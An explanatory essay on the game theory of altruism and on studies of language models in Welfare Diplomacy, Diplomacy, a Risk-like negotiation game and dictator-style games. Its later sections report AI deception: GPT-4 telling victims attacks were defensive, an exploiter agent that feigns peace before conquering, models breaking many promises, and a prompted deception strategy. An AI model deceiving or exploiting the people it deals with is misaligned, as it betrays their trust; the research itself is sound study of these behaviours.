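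Ana and Ben are playing a congestion game, in which players choose among resources that get slower as more players use them. Caragiannis and co-authors worked out the price of anarchy for such games when delays rise in a straight line with the number of users and all players are equally altruistic. Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues (2014), in *Altruism and Its Impact on the Price of Anarchy*, restate the result with a parameter that is the same as the welfare weight *w*:

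price of anarchy = (5 + 4*w*) ÷ (2 + *w*)

This gives 2.5 for selfish players and 3 for players who count everyone equally. Ana and Ben could reach 3 themselves if they needed an extra 20 minutes to get to the farther road instead of 15. At *w* = 1, each would then be just willing to stay on a 30-minute trip, which is three times as long as necessary.

Chen and colleagues' explanation is that a change of route affects many people, so more states are stable when players take all of those people into account. Some of the additional stable states are bad, but others are good. The total cost in the *best* equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + *w*) times the minimum in these games, and this limit falls from 2 to 1 as altruism rises. Apt and Schäfer's selfishness level would not reflect the additional bad equilibria, because it depends only on whether the best outcome is an equilibrium.

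The effect can be much larger when players split the price of each facility they use. With *n* players, the worst-case ratio is *n*/(1 − *w*). For two players, this is 2 if they are selfish and 4 at a weight of 1/2, and it grows without limit as the weight approaches 1. Players may all keep paying for an overpriced facility because anyone who left would increase the bill for the rest.

These are worst cases, and in some games altruism improves even the worst case. If each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and delays are linear, the price of anarchy falls from 4/3 with selfish drivers to 1 with fully altruistic ones. The same drop occurs in games where each player picks a single machine from a common list, as the share of complete altruists grows from none to all. But Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, note that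 altruists among selfish drivers can worsen congestion on some road networks. They look for conditions that rule this out in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study of whether altruism more often helps or harms the group.

Milchtaich shows more generally that, in symmetric games, the group's payoff can't fall if concern for others grows gradually and players stay at a stable equilibrium. It can fall only at unstable equilibria, which players tend to leave after a small disturbance. In one example, two firms that sell the same product have two equilibria. As their concern for each other grows, profits rise at the stable equilibrium and fall at the unstable one. This result would help Ana and Ben if they started on the nearer roads, because growing concern would never move them off, but not if they started on the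 farther ones.

A different kind of concern would help Ana and Ben. Alger and Weibull (2017), in *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, compare altruists with "moralists", who give some weight to what their own payoff would be if others acted as they do. A moralist Ana compares her present 25 minutes with a mixture of 20 (if she switches alone) and 10 (if Ben switches too), so she switches however small that weight is. In a game where people choose between a good and a bad convention, Alger and Weibull find that enough morality removes the bad equilibrium, but no amount of altruism does. However, a single moralist among selfish people may follow the good convention alone, which leaves everybody less well coordinated.

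Ana and Ben could also phone each other and agree to use the nearer roads. Neither would want to break the agreement, so it needs no enforcement. The harm therefore depends on players being unable to coordinate a joint move, as well as on a bad starting point and on individual moves that noticeably hurt others.

### Threats that nobody believes

Selfish players can sustain cooperation in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by threatening to stop cooperating. Bernheim and Stark (1988) pointed out in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists may find such agreements hard to enforce because they are reluctant to punish betrayals. In *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, Povey (2010) quotes their warning that others may see an altruist as a "softy".

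For example, suppose two players indefinitely repeat the dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each values a point in the next round at a fraction δ of a point in this one. A common strategy, the grim trigger, is to cooperate until somebody defects and then defect forever. If both players use it, a selfish player who defects gains 2 points in that round (5 instead of 3) but loses 2 points in every later round (1 instead of 3). The later losses deter defection if δ is at least 1/2.

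A little concern for the other player makes cooperation easier, because defecting hurts somebody the player cares about. The δ required falls to 1/3 as the weight on the other's payoff rises to 1/4. Above 1/4, the threat of punishment is no longer credible, because a player would rather be exploited than punish. But until the weight reaches 2/3, the player still prefers to defect against a cooperator if nothing deters it. Alger and Weibull, who use the same game with all payoffs doubled, conclude that between 1/4 and 2/3 the grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation, however patient the players are.

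But they analyse only that strategy, and these players could use another punishment. After a defection, the defector would have to cooperate from then on while the other player defects. Both would comply, because for weights between 1/4 and 2/3 a single round is a game of Chicken, and this is one of its equilibria. At a weight of 1/2, the defector's weighted payoff would drop from 4.5 a round to 2.5, which is enough to deter defection if δ is at least 1/5, whereas selfish players need a δ of at least 1/2. Moderate altruists who can agree on this punishment therefore find cooperation easier to sustain than selfish players do. The harmful result arises in this game only if mutual defection is the only punishment they can use.

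That way out is less readily available in Bernheim and Stark's own example, which Alger and Weibull rework. In each round, two players choose how much to claim of some goods, up to 99%. A player's payoff rises with its own claim and falls with the other's, and both do best over time if each claims half. If cooperation breaks down, selfish players claim 99% each, while altruists who give the other's payoff a weight of 1/9 claim 90%. The breakdown is less unpleasant for altruists, so it deters them less. The δ required to sustain cooperation rises from about 0.25 to more than 0.33, even though altruists are less tempted to cheat.

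Which effect is stronger depends on how much players give up to cooperate. In Nakao (2008), *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, two players give each other gifts, and a gift of size *a* lowers the giver's payoff by *a* raised to some power. When the power is 2, more altruism always makes cooperation easier. When it is above 2, small gifts lower the giver's payoff so little that even slightly altruistic players keep giving them after a betrayal, which weakens the punishment. At a power of 4, cooperation can be hardest for players with moderate concern for each other, because egoists can punish each other effectively and complete altruists have no conflict.

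The evidence on people is mixed. Nakao cites two studies of group lending, in which borrowers are responsible for each other's debts. One attributes the failure of a German lending scheme in nineteenth-century Ireland to borrowers' reluctance to penalise people they were close to, and the other finds lower repayment among more altruistic groups in Thailand. But close-knit groups may differ from others in ways besides altruism. In a laboratory repeated dilemma, Dreber, Fudenberg and Rand compared how much people cooperated with how much they gave away in a separate task. Generous people cooperated more only when repetition could not sustain cooperation among selfish players. When it could, generosity made no detectable difference, so the experiment doesn't show altruists doing worse.

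Players avoid this problem if their concern for others depends on how the others behave. Chen and colleagues mention two families of models, one in which players are generous only to other generous types, and one in which they respond to kindness with kindness and to hostility with hostility. A player whose concern disappears after a betrayal can punish it as credibly as an egoist can. The average participant in Charness and Rabin's study, who defects against a defector, could therefore use the grim trigger after all.

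### The Samaritan's dilemma

The economist James Buchanan described a related difficulty in a 1975 essay, reprinted as Buchanan (2025), *The Samaritan's Dilemma*. Someone who can count on help has less reason to help themselves.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person can earn 3 by working, and a Samaritan then decides whether to give aid at a cost of 2. Aid is worth 4 to a person who hasn't worked and 1 to a person who has. A selfish Samaritan never gives aid, so the person works and the two payoffs add up to 3. A Samaritan with a weight above 1/2 helps a person who hasn't worked, because 4 × *w* is then more than 2. The person foresees this, doesn't work and receives 4. The Samaritan loses 2, so the total is 2.

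Complete impartiality doesn't solve the problem. A Samaritan with *w* = 1 wants the highest total, so will still help once the person has nothing, because aid then raises the total from 0 to 2. If the Samaritan made a mistake, it was being predictable. The Samaritan would do better by committing in advance not to help, if the person believed the commitment.

Bernheim and Stark argue that altruists may take otherwise undesirable actions to discourage exploitation, leaving all parties worse off. Mutual concern can also leave both people worse off. Alger and Weibull cite work by Lindbeck and Weibull on people who save too little for old age because each expects the other to help. Both would be better off if they could commit not to help each other.

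The well-known "rotten kid theorem" supports the opposite conclusion. It holds that selfish children will act in the family's interest if an altruistic parent distributes money afterwards, since each child's share depends on how the family does. *Samaritan vs Rotten Kid* (Dijkstra, 2006) works out when each argument applies. An altruist who moves last can reach her best outcome only if the selfish players can't manipulate "the price" of their own payoff, meaning how much she must give up to make them better off. The person in the example above manipulates it by not working, because the same 2 points of help are then worth 4 to them instead of 1. An altruist who moves first can reach her best outcome only if a small change in a selfish player's action affects nobody else's payoff.

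Buchanan made no assumption about why the Samaritan helps. *Altruism and Strategic Courage. Inside Buchanan's Samaritan's Dilemma* adds altruism to the model and finds that altruism alone can't account for the dilemma. The Samaritan must also dislike helping people who give nothing back. According to Dughera and Marciano (2025), in *Post-contractual Anarchy and the Samaritan's Dilemma*, Buchanan's proposed remedies were an ethic of individual responsibility and institutions that take the decision away from the Samaritan. A rule of helping only people who couldn't have worked would serve the same purpose, if the Samaritan can tell who they are.

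The loss in the example arises because only the Samaritan cares about the other player's payoff. Not working raises the recipient's payoff by 1 point and lowers the Samaritan's by 2, so a recipient who gave the Samaritan's payoff a weight above 1/2 would work.

### When selfish players take over

The last difficulty arises when more successful behaviour spreads. In the 3, 2, 1, 0 dilemma, a player with a weight above 1/2 always cooperates. Suppose such players make up a share *p* of a large population, the rest always defect, and pairs form at random. Cooperators earn 2*p* on average and defectors earn 1 + 2*p*. Defectors always average 1 point more, so if people copy whoever earns more, cooperation dies out and the average payoff drops to 1. Peaceful agents in Welfare Diplomacy face a similar danger when an aggressor joins the game. The group loses the benefits of concern for others, but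 ends up no worse off than if everyone had been selfish from the start.

Unconditional cooperators can survive if they meet each other often enough. If a share *r* of each player's meetings are with its own type and the rest are random, cooperators earn more than defectors when *r* is above 1/2. This is an instance of Hamilton's rule from biology, which says that natural selection favors helping a relative when relatedness times the relative's benefit exceeds the helper's loss. Here the benefit is 2 and the loss is 1, so full siblings, whose relatedness is 1/2, are exactly at the threshold.

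Conditional cooperators need less protection. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 20 points each, while two constant defectors earn 10 each. When a tit-for-tat player meets a constant defector, the tit-for-tat player earns 9 points and the defector earns 12. Even with random pairing, tit-for-tat therefore earns more on average than constant defection once more than a ninth of the population uses it.

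In *Is altruism evolutionarily stable?*, Bester and Güth (1994) asked whether selection could favour altruistic *preferences* instead of a fixed action. Their players choose rationally given what they care about, but succeed according to their material payoffs alone. Whether selection favours altruism depends on whether the players' actions are strategic complements, where more effort by one makes more effort worthwhile for the other, or strategic substitutes, where it makes less effort worthwhile.

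Take two partners in a joint project, each with a payoff of

own effort × (12 + 0.8 × other's effort − own effort)

and suppose that each can see how much the other cares. Working out the equilibrium efforts gives these payoffs:

| | Against a selfish partner | Against a caring partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Selfish player earns** | 100 | 131 |
| **Caring player (*w* = 2/3) earns** | 103 | 151 |

A caring player does better than a selfish one against either kind of partner. Its extra effort alone would lower its own payoff, but the partner notices and works harder too. A selfish newcomer in a population of caring players would earn 131 while the others earned 151, so selfishness wouldn't spread.

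This depends on players seeing each other's preferences. If a selfish partner wrongly believed that the caring player was selfish, it would not increase its effort, and the caring player would earn only 93. It also depends on the 0.8 being positive. If it were negative, as when two firms sell in the same market, a caring player would hold back and a selfish rival would expand to take advantage. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* reports that later extensions of Bester and Güth's model explain stable spite in games where players' actions harm each other.

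The answer is less clear in other settings. *Altruism and Envy in Contests* (Konrad, 2002) found that, in contests, a certain mixture of altruists and envious players is stable and does better than a population of egoists. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2012) found that when preferences are private but similar players tend to meet each other, selection favours a blend of self-interest and the kind of morality that would have made Ana switch roads.

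## What changes when a diplomacy game rewards welfare instead of conquest?

Diplomacy is a board game from 1959 in which seven players lead the European powers of the early twentieth century. The map has 34 supply centres, and each centre a player controls can support one army or fleet. In spring and autumn, players exchange private messages and then submit their orders simultaneously. In winter, players who have gained centres that year may build units, and those who have lost centres must remove units. The first player to hold 18 centres wins. Promises are not binding, so alliances form and break throughout the game. In 2022, Meta's Cicero became the first AI system to reach human-level play in the version with messages.

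In 2023, Mukobi and colleagues changed the scoring of Diplomacy to make it a test of cooperation. In their variant, Welfare Diplomacy, all seven players can do well at once. The language models they tested are now several generations old, but other researchers still use the game.

### Why standard Diplomacy can't measure social welfare

Suppose a win is worth 1 point and players who agree to a draw split that point. The payoffs then always add up to 1, so no move can help the group as a whole, just as in chess or poker.

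Standard Diplomacy can't reveal a player's welfare weight either. If the total is fixed, the others' payoffs are the total minus the player's own, so the weighted payoff becomes

(1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × total

The second part never changes, so a player with any weight below 1 ranks the outcomes as a selfish player does, and a player with a weight of 1 doesn't care who wins.

Two players can still help each other, but only at the expense of the other five. Mukobi and colleagues expected a skilled player to spend much of its effort on deceiving and undermining rivals. They wanted a game that meets three criteria:

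- **Cooperation is possible and rational.** Some Nash equilibria should be better for everyone than others, and reaching the better ones should take real cooperative skill.
- **Skilled play is mostly cooperative.** The best equilibria for the group should leave little use for betrayal, or for alliances against a third party.
- **Players have something to bargain over.** They should disagree about which of the good, stable outcomes to choose, and risk a worse one if they can't agree.

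### The new rules

Welfare Diplomacy changes three rules:

1. After each winter, every player receives Welfare Points equal to its number of supply centres minus its number of units.
2. The game ends after a fixed number of years, not when somebody reaches 18 centres.
3. Each player tries to collect as many Welfare Points as it can for itself, and there is no winner.

The players are as self-interested as before, but they now gain by keeping fewer units than they have centres. A player with five centres and five units earns no points that year. If it disbands all its units, it earns 5 points, but a neighbour may be tempted to take its undefended centres.

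The points that all players earn in a year add up to the number of owned centres minus the number of units on the board. Conquering a rival's centre doesn't change this total, but each unit a player keeps, for attack or defence, lowers it by 1. A high total is therefore a sign that players disarmed, but not that they cared about each other. Even a player with a welfare weight of 0 has good reason to disarm if it expects the others to disarm too and to punish an attacker.

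Mukobi and colleagues also considered other scoring rules. The website webDiplomacy uses two, which divide a fixed number of points when nobody wins. One gives all survivors equal shares, and the other gives shares in proportion to the square of each player's number of centres. A third option was to end the game after a set time and give each player points equal to, for example, the square root of its number of centres. The total then isn't fixed, and the rule discourages risky wars, since a player with five centres gains 0.21 points by adding one but loses 0.24 by dropping to four. But players could do well under it by taking the neutral centres and then sitting still. Mukobi and colleagues wanted to test whether players could disarm together, which is harder because they must find a plan that never tempts anyone to grab the others' centres.

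### When disarming is an equilibrium

The full game is too complex for a proof, so Mukobi and colleagues analysed a toy version. Each player starts with one unit in a home province, which borders a neutral province. The neutral provinces all border each other, and every province contains a supply centre. The players follow a plan in which each takes its neutral centre in the first year, waits until some year *k*, and disbands its units that winter. If anyone departs from the plan, the others retaliate by seizing that player's centres.

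Before year *k*, each player has two centres and one unit, so it earns 1 point a year. From year *k* on, it earns 2. Over a game of *T* years, each player gets

2*T* − *k* + 1

In a ten-year game, each player scores 20 points if everyone disarms in the first winter and 11 if everyone waits until the last.

With at least six players, the plan is a Nash equilibrium for every *k* except *T* − 2. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but harder to enforce. If all players wait until the final winter, the only deviation worth considering is disbanding early, and the others already have units nearby that can take the empty centres. If they all disarm in the first winter, one player could keep its unit or build new ones, and the others would then have to rebuild and coordinate their moves against it.

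The exception near the end of the game shows how the deterrent works. Suppose everybody is due to disband two years before the final one, but one player keeps its unit and builds another:

| Year | Points for following the plan | Points for attacking |
|---|---|---|
| *T* − 2 | 2 | 0 (two centres, two units) |
| *T* − 1 | 2 | 3 (four centres, one unit) |
| *T* | 2 | 4 (four centres, no units) |
| **Total** | **6** | **7** |

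The attacker comes out a point ahead because the game ends before the others can take its centres. With one more year, the others could take all its centres, and the attacker would have 7 points instead of 8. With one year less, it would get at most 0 + 4, which is no better than 2 + 2.

Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem shows that retaliation would make an attack unprofitable, but not that the other players would retaliate. A punisher loses a point a year for each unit it keeps, so it may prefer to leave retaliation to others. This is the problem of credible threats again, here among selfish players. The claim that the full game has similar equilibria is a conjecture.

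### A province that two players want

In a second toy game, two players share one neutral province. The group does best if one takes it and the other stays at home. Over ten years, the player that stays at home then gets 10 points and everybody else gets 20. Both ways of assigning the province are Pareto-efficient equilibria (unless the game lasts exactly three years), and each of the two players prefers the equilibrium in which the other gives way. If both try to enter, neither succeeds. If they keep trying for the whole game, each is left with one centre and one unit and earns nothing, so giving way is still better than a deadlock.

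Concern for others doesn't settle this dispute. The total is the same whoever gets the province, so two players with a welfare weight of 1 would still have to agree on who stays at home. Mukobi and colleagues expect similar conflicts on the real map, for example between Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey over Serbia, Rumania, Bulgaria and Greece.

### Scoring the group and its defences

Each player's payoff *u* is its Welfare Points divided by the number of years played. The main score for the group is root Nash welfare:

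(*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7)

This is the Nash product with every disagreement point set to 0. Taking the seventh root turns it back into points per player per year.

The upper bound comes from a fixed policy in which the players peacefully divide the 34 centres in the first year and then disband everything. Since 34 isn't divisible by seven, six players get five centres and one (Italy) gets four. The best possible score is therefore

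(5⁶ × 4)^(1/7) ≈ 4.84

If one player held ten centres and the other six held four each, the average would be the same, but root Nash welfare would drop to about 4.56.

A group of trusting players could score well and still collapse when somebody attacks, so Mukobi and colleagues also measure exploitability. They replace one or two players with exploiters and compare what those countries earn with what they earned when everybody followed the original strategy:

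exploitability = max over coalitions *C* of [ min over members *i* of *C* of (*u*ᵢ as an exploiter − *u*ᵢ originally) ]

For each coalition, the formula takes the smallest gain of any member, then picks the coalition where this gain is largest. If two exploiters gain 3 points and 1 point a year, their coalition counts as gaining 1. A positive result means that every member of some coalition gains from the attack.

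Nobody can check all possible deviations in a game this large, so the researchers built one kind of exploiter and had it play as several countries. This test can show that a group is vulnerable, but a group that resists this exploiter may still be vulnerable to others.

### What the models of 2023 did

Mukobi and colleagues tested GPT-4, the base version of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2 and Llama 2 70B. Each model played all seven countries in five ten-year games per condition, with three rounds of messages per turn.

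GPT-4 had the highest root Nash welfare and Claude Instant the lowest. Mukobi and colleagues write in their introduction that most of their agents attained high welfare, but in their detailed results many of the models did no better than a policy that chooses moves at random, or did worse. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 did better than that policy. All the models held fewer centres on average than the ideal policy, so they lost points by leaving neutral centres unclaimed as well as by keeping units. Llama 2 captured no new centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding units and building them.

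Before the experiments, the researchers described the game's rules to Diplomacy players online and asked how people would play. The respondents, none of whom had tried the game, expected more stable alliances than usual and heavy disarmament near the end. They thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would reach an agreement early and keep to it.

GPT-4's games came close to that. Its players proposed non-aggression pacts on the first turn, took neutral centres and soon began to disband their units. They never rearmed, and in their private reasoning they didn't consider attacking anyone. They also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria announced a move towards Bulgaria but dropped the plan as soon as Turkey said it wanted the province. The game offers plenty to bargain over, but we can learn little from these results about how well GPT-4 could bargain.

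The scoring rule seems to have made a difference. In standard Diplomacy, GPT-4 planned attacks on other players and told its victims that the moves were defensive. Players also took centres from each other much more often than in Welfare Diplomacy. Even so, GPT-4 fought much less in the standard game than people typically do.

### One attacker is enough

The exploiter combines a language model with a program built for conquest. It begins by playing like the peaceful GPT-4 agent. Once the other players have ten or fewer units between them, or after three years, it hands over to a program that other researchers had trained by trial and error to win standard Diplomacy without messages. When the exploiter has more than ten centres, or two years remain, it goes back to playing like GPT-4, disarms and collects points from its conquests. Mukobi and colleagues first tried telling language models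 to exploit the others, but this worked much less well.

A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but had a lower exploitability score, because they had to share the gains and the formula counts only the less successful one. The researchers ran just one game for each set of exploiters, so the size of the gains is uncertain.

GPT-4's players kept trusting the exploiter long after it had turned on them. In one game, Germany took a home centre from England and built three new units. France, with one unit left, wrote to Germany, "I'm glad to see our peaceful coexistence continues." In its private reasoning, Austria raised concerns about Germany's aggression and mentioned staying competitive with France, which had the most points, although the game has no winner. Austria still disbanded its last unit. In another game, Russia captured all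 of Turkey's centres, but Turkey remained "optimistic about our collective commitment to peace and welfare."

In the toy game, disarmament is stable because the players punish anyone who attacks. GPT-4's players disarmed but didn't punish, so their peace lasted only as long as nobody attacked. Mukobi and colleagues conclude that the models lack the capability to punish defectors, but their evidence doesn't rule out a lack of inclination. GPT-4 planned for defence and attack in standard Diplomacy, so some of its passivity may have come from rules that emphasise welfare.

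### What the messages contribute

Banning messages significantly reduced Nash welfare in Welfare Diplomacy, and more rounds of messages tended to raise it. The models' basic competence, such as giving valid orders, was about the same with or without messages. This suggests that messages helped the models cooperate, not just play competently.

A newer study, *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?* (Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae, 2026), supports this. It used Welfare Diplomacy to test how translation errors affect negotiation. Gemma 4 31B played all seven countries in four-year games, with five rounds of messages per phase and five games per condition. Nash welfare was higher when players could exchange meaningful messages than when they exchanged none. It was also higher than when they sent random messages, which shows that the content matters.

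In other games, Mohammed and colleagues had England, Italy, Russia and Turkey write in English while Germany, France and Austria wrote in German, French or Arabic. One of five translation models passed messages between the two groups. Welfare stayed fairly stable, but failed orders and clashes between units varied more. The models mistranslated "disarmament" as its opposite 46 times over 75 games. Games with more of these errors tended to have more clashes (a correlation of 0.34) but not noticeably lower welfare. The researchers stress that this doesn't show the errors caused the clashes. These games also didn't include an exploiter, so it's unclear whether a newer model would defend itself better than GPT-4 did.

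*DSGBench* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a broader benchmark, uses Welfare Diplomacy to help score strategic planning, social reasoning and teamwork. It also includes StarCraft II, Civilization, Street Fighter III, Werewolf and Stratego.

Mukobi and colleagues list several limits of their work. Most games used more than three million tokens (the word fragments that models read), so they could run only five per condition. Apart from the exploiters, each model played only with copies of itself. The scores depend entirely on payoffs, so they can't be used to tell cooperation from collusion. Because the variant is new, there are no skilled human players to compare the models with. Nobody knows how well results from Diplomacy carry over to real negotiations.

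### When negotiators play to win

Two later projects tested newer models in games that still have a winner. For *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026) built software that lets ordinary language models play standard Diplomacy and exchange messages. For *Cooperate to Compete*, O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) designed a smaller game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to control two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. Once per turn, a player can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, but no rule makes players keep their deals. A player can also help another by placing troops on its territory.

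| | Welfare Diplomacy | Standard Diplomacy (Duffy and colleagues) | Cooperate to Compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Players** | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| **A player's goal** | most Welfare Points for itself | 18 of 34 centres | two assigned regions, before anyone else succeeds |
| **Can everyone do well?** | yes | no | no |
| **Main scores** | root Nash welfare, exploitability | survival, centres, early victory | win rate |

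In the main test by Duffy and colleagues, one model plays France in 20 games, up to the game year 1925, against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. Its score is the number of years it survives plus the centres it holds, with a bonus for winning early. The other six countries' results don't count toward the score. For example, a France that survives all 25 years and holds 16 centres without winning scores 41. In their table of 12 models, OpenAI's o3 had the highest average, at 41.2, followed by Kimi-K2 at 40.6. Gemma 3 12B was last at 29.4.

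Passive play lowers a model's score in this game, but in Welfare Diplomacy it can look like cooperation. With a basic prompt, Mistral-Small ordered its units to stay put 58.9% of the time. Prompts that urged attack reduced this to 24.1%, and similar prompts raised Devstral-Small's wins as France from three in ten games to nine. The models' caution was easy to change, so it probably had little to do with concern for others. Duffy and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little Diplomacy strategy in training.

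The researchers also tracked promises in eight games for each of four models. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35.2% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51.2%. All four models broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's unit. Staying neutral usually requires less sacrifice, so this is the pattern we would expect from self-interested players. Some broken promises may have been mistakes, because a failure to act counted as a breach and the models in the main test gave invalid orders 6% to 14% of the time. GPT-4o did the judging, and its repeated judgements of the same messages agreed 84% of the time.

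Good relations may hold a player back in a game of conquest. The other countries rated o3 as friendlier than Kimi-K2. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points in games without messages, but its lead in games with messages was small and could easily have been due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3 was reluctant to take territory from its friends, but they don't report whether the two leads differ by more than chance.

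In Cooperate to Compete, players need each other even though only one can win. O'Neill and colleagues ran more than 1,100 games with six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In 82 of the games, a person played against three models. People won 41.5% of these games. When models played from the same starting positions, they won 22.0% on average, although Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6%.

People drove harder bargains than the models. They promised to send troops to help another player in about 6% of deals, compared with 38% for the average model. They also reached a deal in fewer of their negotiations. The models did so in 94.0%, while O'Neill and colleagues give both 73.5% and 83.5% for people.

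The researchers then changed how one player in each game negotiated, using 162 starting positions:

| Change to one player | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2% |
| No negotiation | 12.3% |
| Only one negotiating partner | 16.7% |
| Instructed to bargain harder | 30.9% |
| Instructed to seek more support | 30.9% |
| Instructed to deceive when necessary | 32.7% |

All differences from the unchanged player are statistically significant except the one for a single partner. The instruction to deceive raised the share of negotiations containing a deceptive message from 21.1% to 83.0%, and the share of agreements the player kept fell from 70.6% to 62.2%.

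Negotiation helps a player win this game, but each extra win for one player is a loss for someone else. The win rate therefore measures how well a player uses cooperation for its own benefit, not whether its deals left the group better off. Training a model to maximise its win rate against trusting opponents would probably teach it to deceive them.

Welfare Diplomacy doesn't fully avoid this problem, because its rules favour peace only if the other players are prepared to defend it. Against GPT-4's players, the exploiter earned more Welfare Points than a peaceful player did, so training a model to maximise its own points against such opponents would reward conquest.

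## How much do language models value the payoffs of others?

Win rates and Welfare Points measure how well a model did in a game, not how much it valued the other players' payoffs. Researchers estimate the latter by offering a player many chances to help someone else, which would reduce its own payoff by varying amounts, and looking at which ones it takes.

### From choices to a weight

The simplest test is the dictator game. One player receives some money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient, who has no say. A selfish player gives nothing, so researchers usually treat the amount given as a measure of altruism.

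It's a poor measure of the welfare weight, though. Giving moves money between players without increasing the total, as sharing does in the trust game, so any player with a weight below 1 should keep everything. An even split suggests a dislike of inequality, or just a habit of splitting evenly.

Varying the price of giving, meaning the amount a player gives up for each dollar the recipient gets, provides more information about *w*. If the recipient gets 4 dollars for every dollar given, giving is the best choice at any *w* above 1/4. If the recipient gets only 25 cents, giving is the best choice only when *w* is above 4. A player's *w* should lie between the highest price it pays and the lowest price it refuses.

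The Slider Measure of social value orientation varies the price over six items. Each item has nine options, evenly spaced between two end points. Suppose a model always picks the option with the smallest gap between the two payments (its own comes first):

| Item | Options run from | to | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100, 50 | 50, 100 | 75, 75 |
| 2 | 85, 15 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
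| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 63, 68 |
| 5 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 85, 85 |
| 6 | 100, 50 | 85, 85 | 85, 85 |
| **Average** | | | **82.2, 74.7** |

Subtracting 50 from both averages leaves 32.2 and 24.7. The second divided by the first is 0.767, which is the tangent of 37.5°. This angle lies between the published cut-offs of 22.45° and 57.15°, so the model counts as prosocial.

A player with a constant weight of 0.6 would choose differently on items 1 and 4, taking (100, 50) and (50, 100), and would score 37.1°. The test barely separates the two players, yet in a dictator game the player with the constant weight would keep all the money and the other would split it evenly.

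People's scores tend to cluster into a prosocial group and an individualistic group. *Cross-Centaur* (Asano, Suganuma and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in a new sample.

### The chatbots of 2023

The best-known estimate for language models comes from Mei, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *A Turing test of whether AI chatbots are behaviorally similar to humans*. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 how they would act in six games, 30 times in each role, and compared the answers with those of 88,595 people, mostly students. They assumed that a player maximises

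*b* × own payoff + (1 − *b*) × partner's payoff

so that *w* = (1 − *b*) ÷ *b*. For each value of *b*, they worked out the best result a player could expect against partners who play as people do, and how far the actual choices fell short of it. The value with the smallest average squared shortfall was 0.5 for both chatbots, which means *w* = 1. For people it was 0.6, or a *w* of about 0.67.

A weakness of this method is that choices made by the dictator in a dictator game, or by the trustee in a trust game, cannot provide evidence against equal weighting (*b* = 0.5). At *b* = 0.5 only the total payoff matters, and neither player can change the total, so every choice from giving nothing to giving everything fits perfectly. In the ultimatum game, where the recipient can reject an offer and leave both players with nothing, the best fit was a purely selfish *b* = 1.

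Games in which cooperation raises the total payoff are better evidence. GPT-4 cooperated in the first round of a five-round Prisoner's Dilemma 91.7% of the time, compared with 45.1% for people, although a selfish player may also cooperate while rounds remain. Mei and colleagues also found that the models' choices depended on the wording of the prompt. GPT-3.5 gave more when it had to explain its choice or when a third party was watching. As the recipient in the ultimatum game, GPT-4 mostly accepted offers as low as $1 when told to act as a mathematician, and mostly demanded $50 when told to act as a legislator.

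The human figure also varies. In an experiment in *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025), people weighted their own payoff about nine times as heavily as the other person's, which is a *w* of roughly 0.11. That figure excludes everyone who put a negative weight on either payoff, including the third of participants who put a negative weight on the other person's. Whether a chatbot is "more altruistic than people" depends a good deal on the people and choices used for comparison.

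### Even splits in newer studies

Later studies also mostly found that models were generous. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B play the dictator game. It gave away 46.4% of the money on average, while people give about 28%. Telling it to be generous raised its average only to 49.1%, and telling it to be selfish lowered it to 22.1%.

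The researchers then compared the model's internal activity under the two instructions and pushed it in the "generous" direction while the model played other games. As the investor in a trust game, the model put in 43.2% of its money instead of 16.4%. A push in the opposite direction reduced this to 2.8%. So something inside the model influences giving in more than one game. But the 16.4% invested without a push is hard to reconcile with a constant weight on others' payoffs, because the model gives away nearly half its money when giving only transfers it, yet invests only a sixth when investing makes the money grow.

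*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the ten open-weight models it tested, which included Gemma 3 and Phi 4, offered close to an even split. When the researchers fitted Fehr and Schmidt's utility function to the models' choices, they estimated a stronger dislike of inequality than is typical of people. This dislike was fragile, as the models tended to keep more when the same decision was presented as a currency exchange. Some of the models' written reasoning referred to the economics literature, so they may partly have been reproducing accounts of such experiments from their training data.

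*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) reports parameters for a Gemma model in the ultimatum game, with α ≈ 0.454 for aversion to having less than the other player and β ≈ 0.542 for aversion to having more. These values correspond to a welfare weight *w* of about 1.18 when the model is ahead and −0.31 when it is behind. In people, α is usually larger than β. The model's α looks too high, however, because a player with that α should reject any offer below about 24% of the pot, and this model accepted any positive offer.

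Averages like these can also hide several kinds of behaviour. *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, another study of the ultimatum game, reports that models' choices depend on the stakes and on whether the opponent is a person or an AI. Some choices resembled profit maximisation, some resembled human choices, and others formed a separate "altruistic" pattern.

### Do the weights carry over to games?

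Language models aren't paid, so when one divides imaginary money, it may just be writing what a decent person would write. It may behave differently when it is playing a game or completing a task. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, found that models mostly scored as prosocial on tests of social value orientation, but doubted that such scores reflect stable dispositions.

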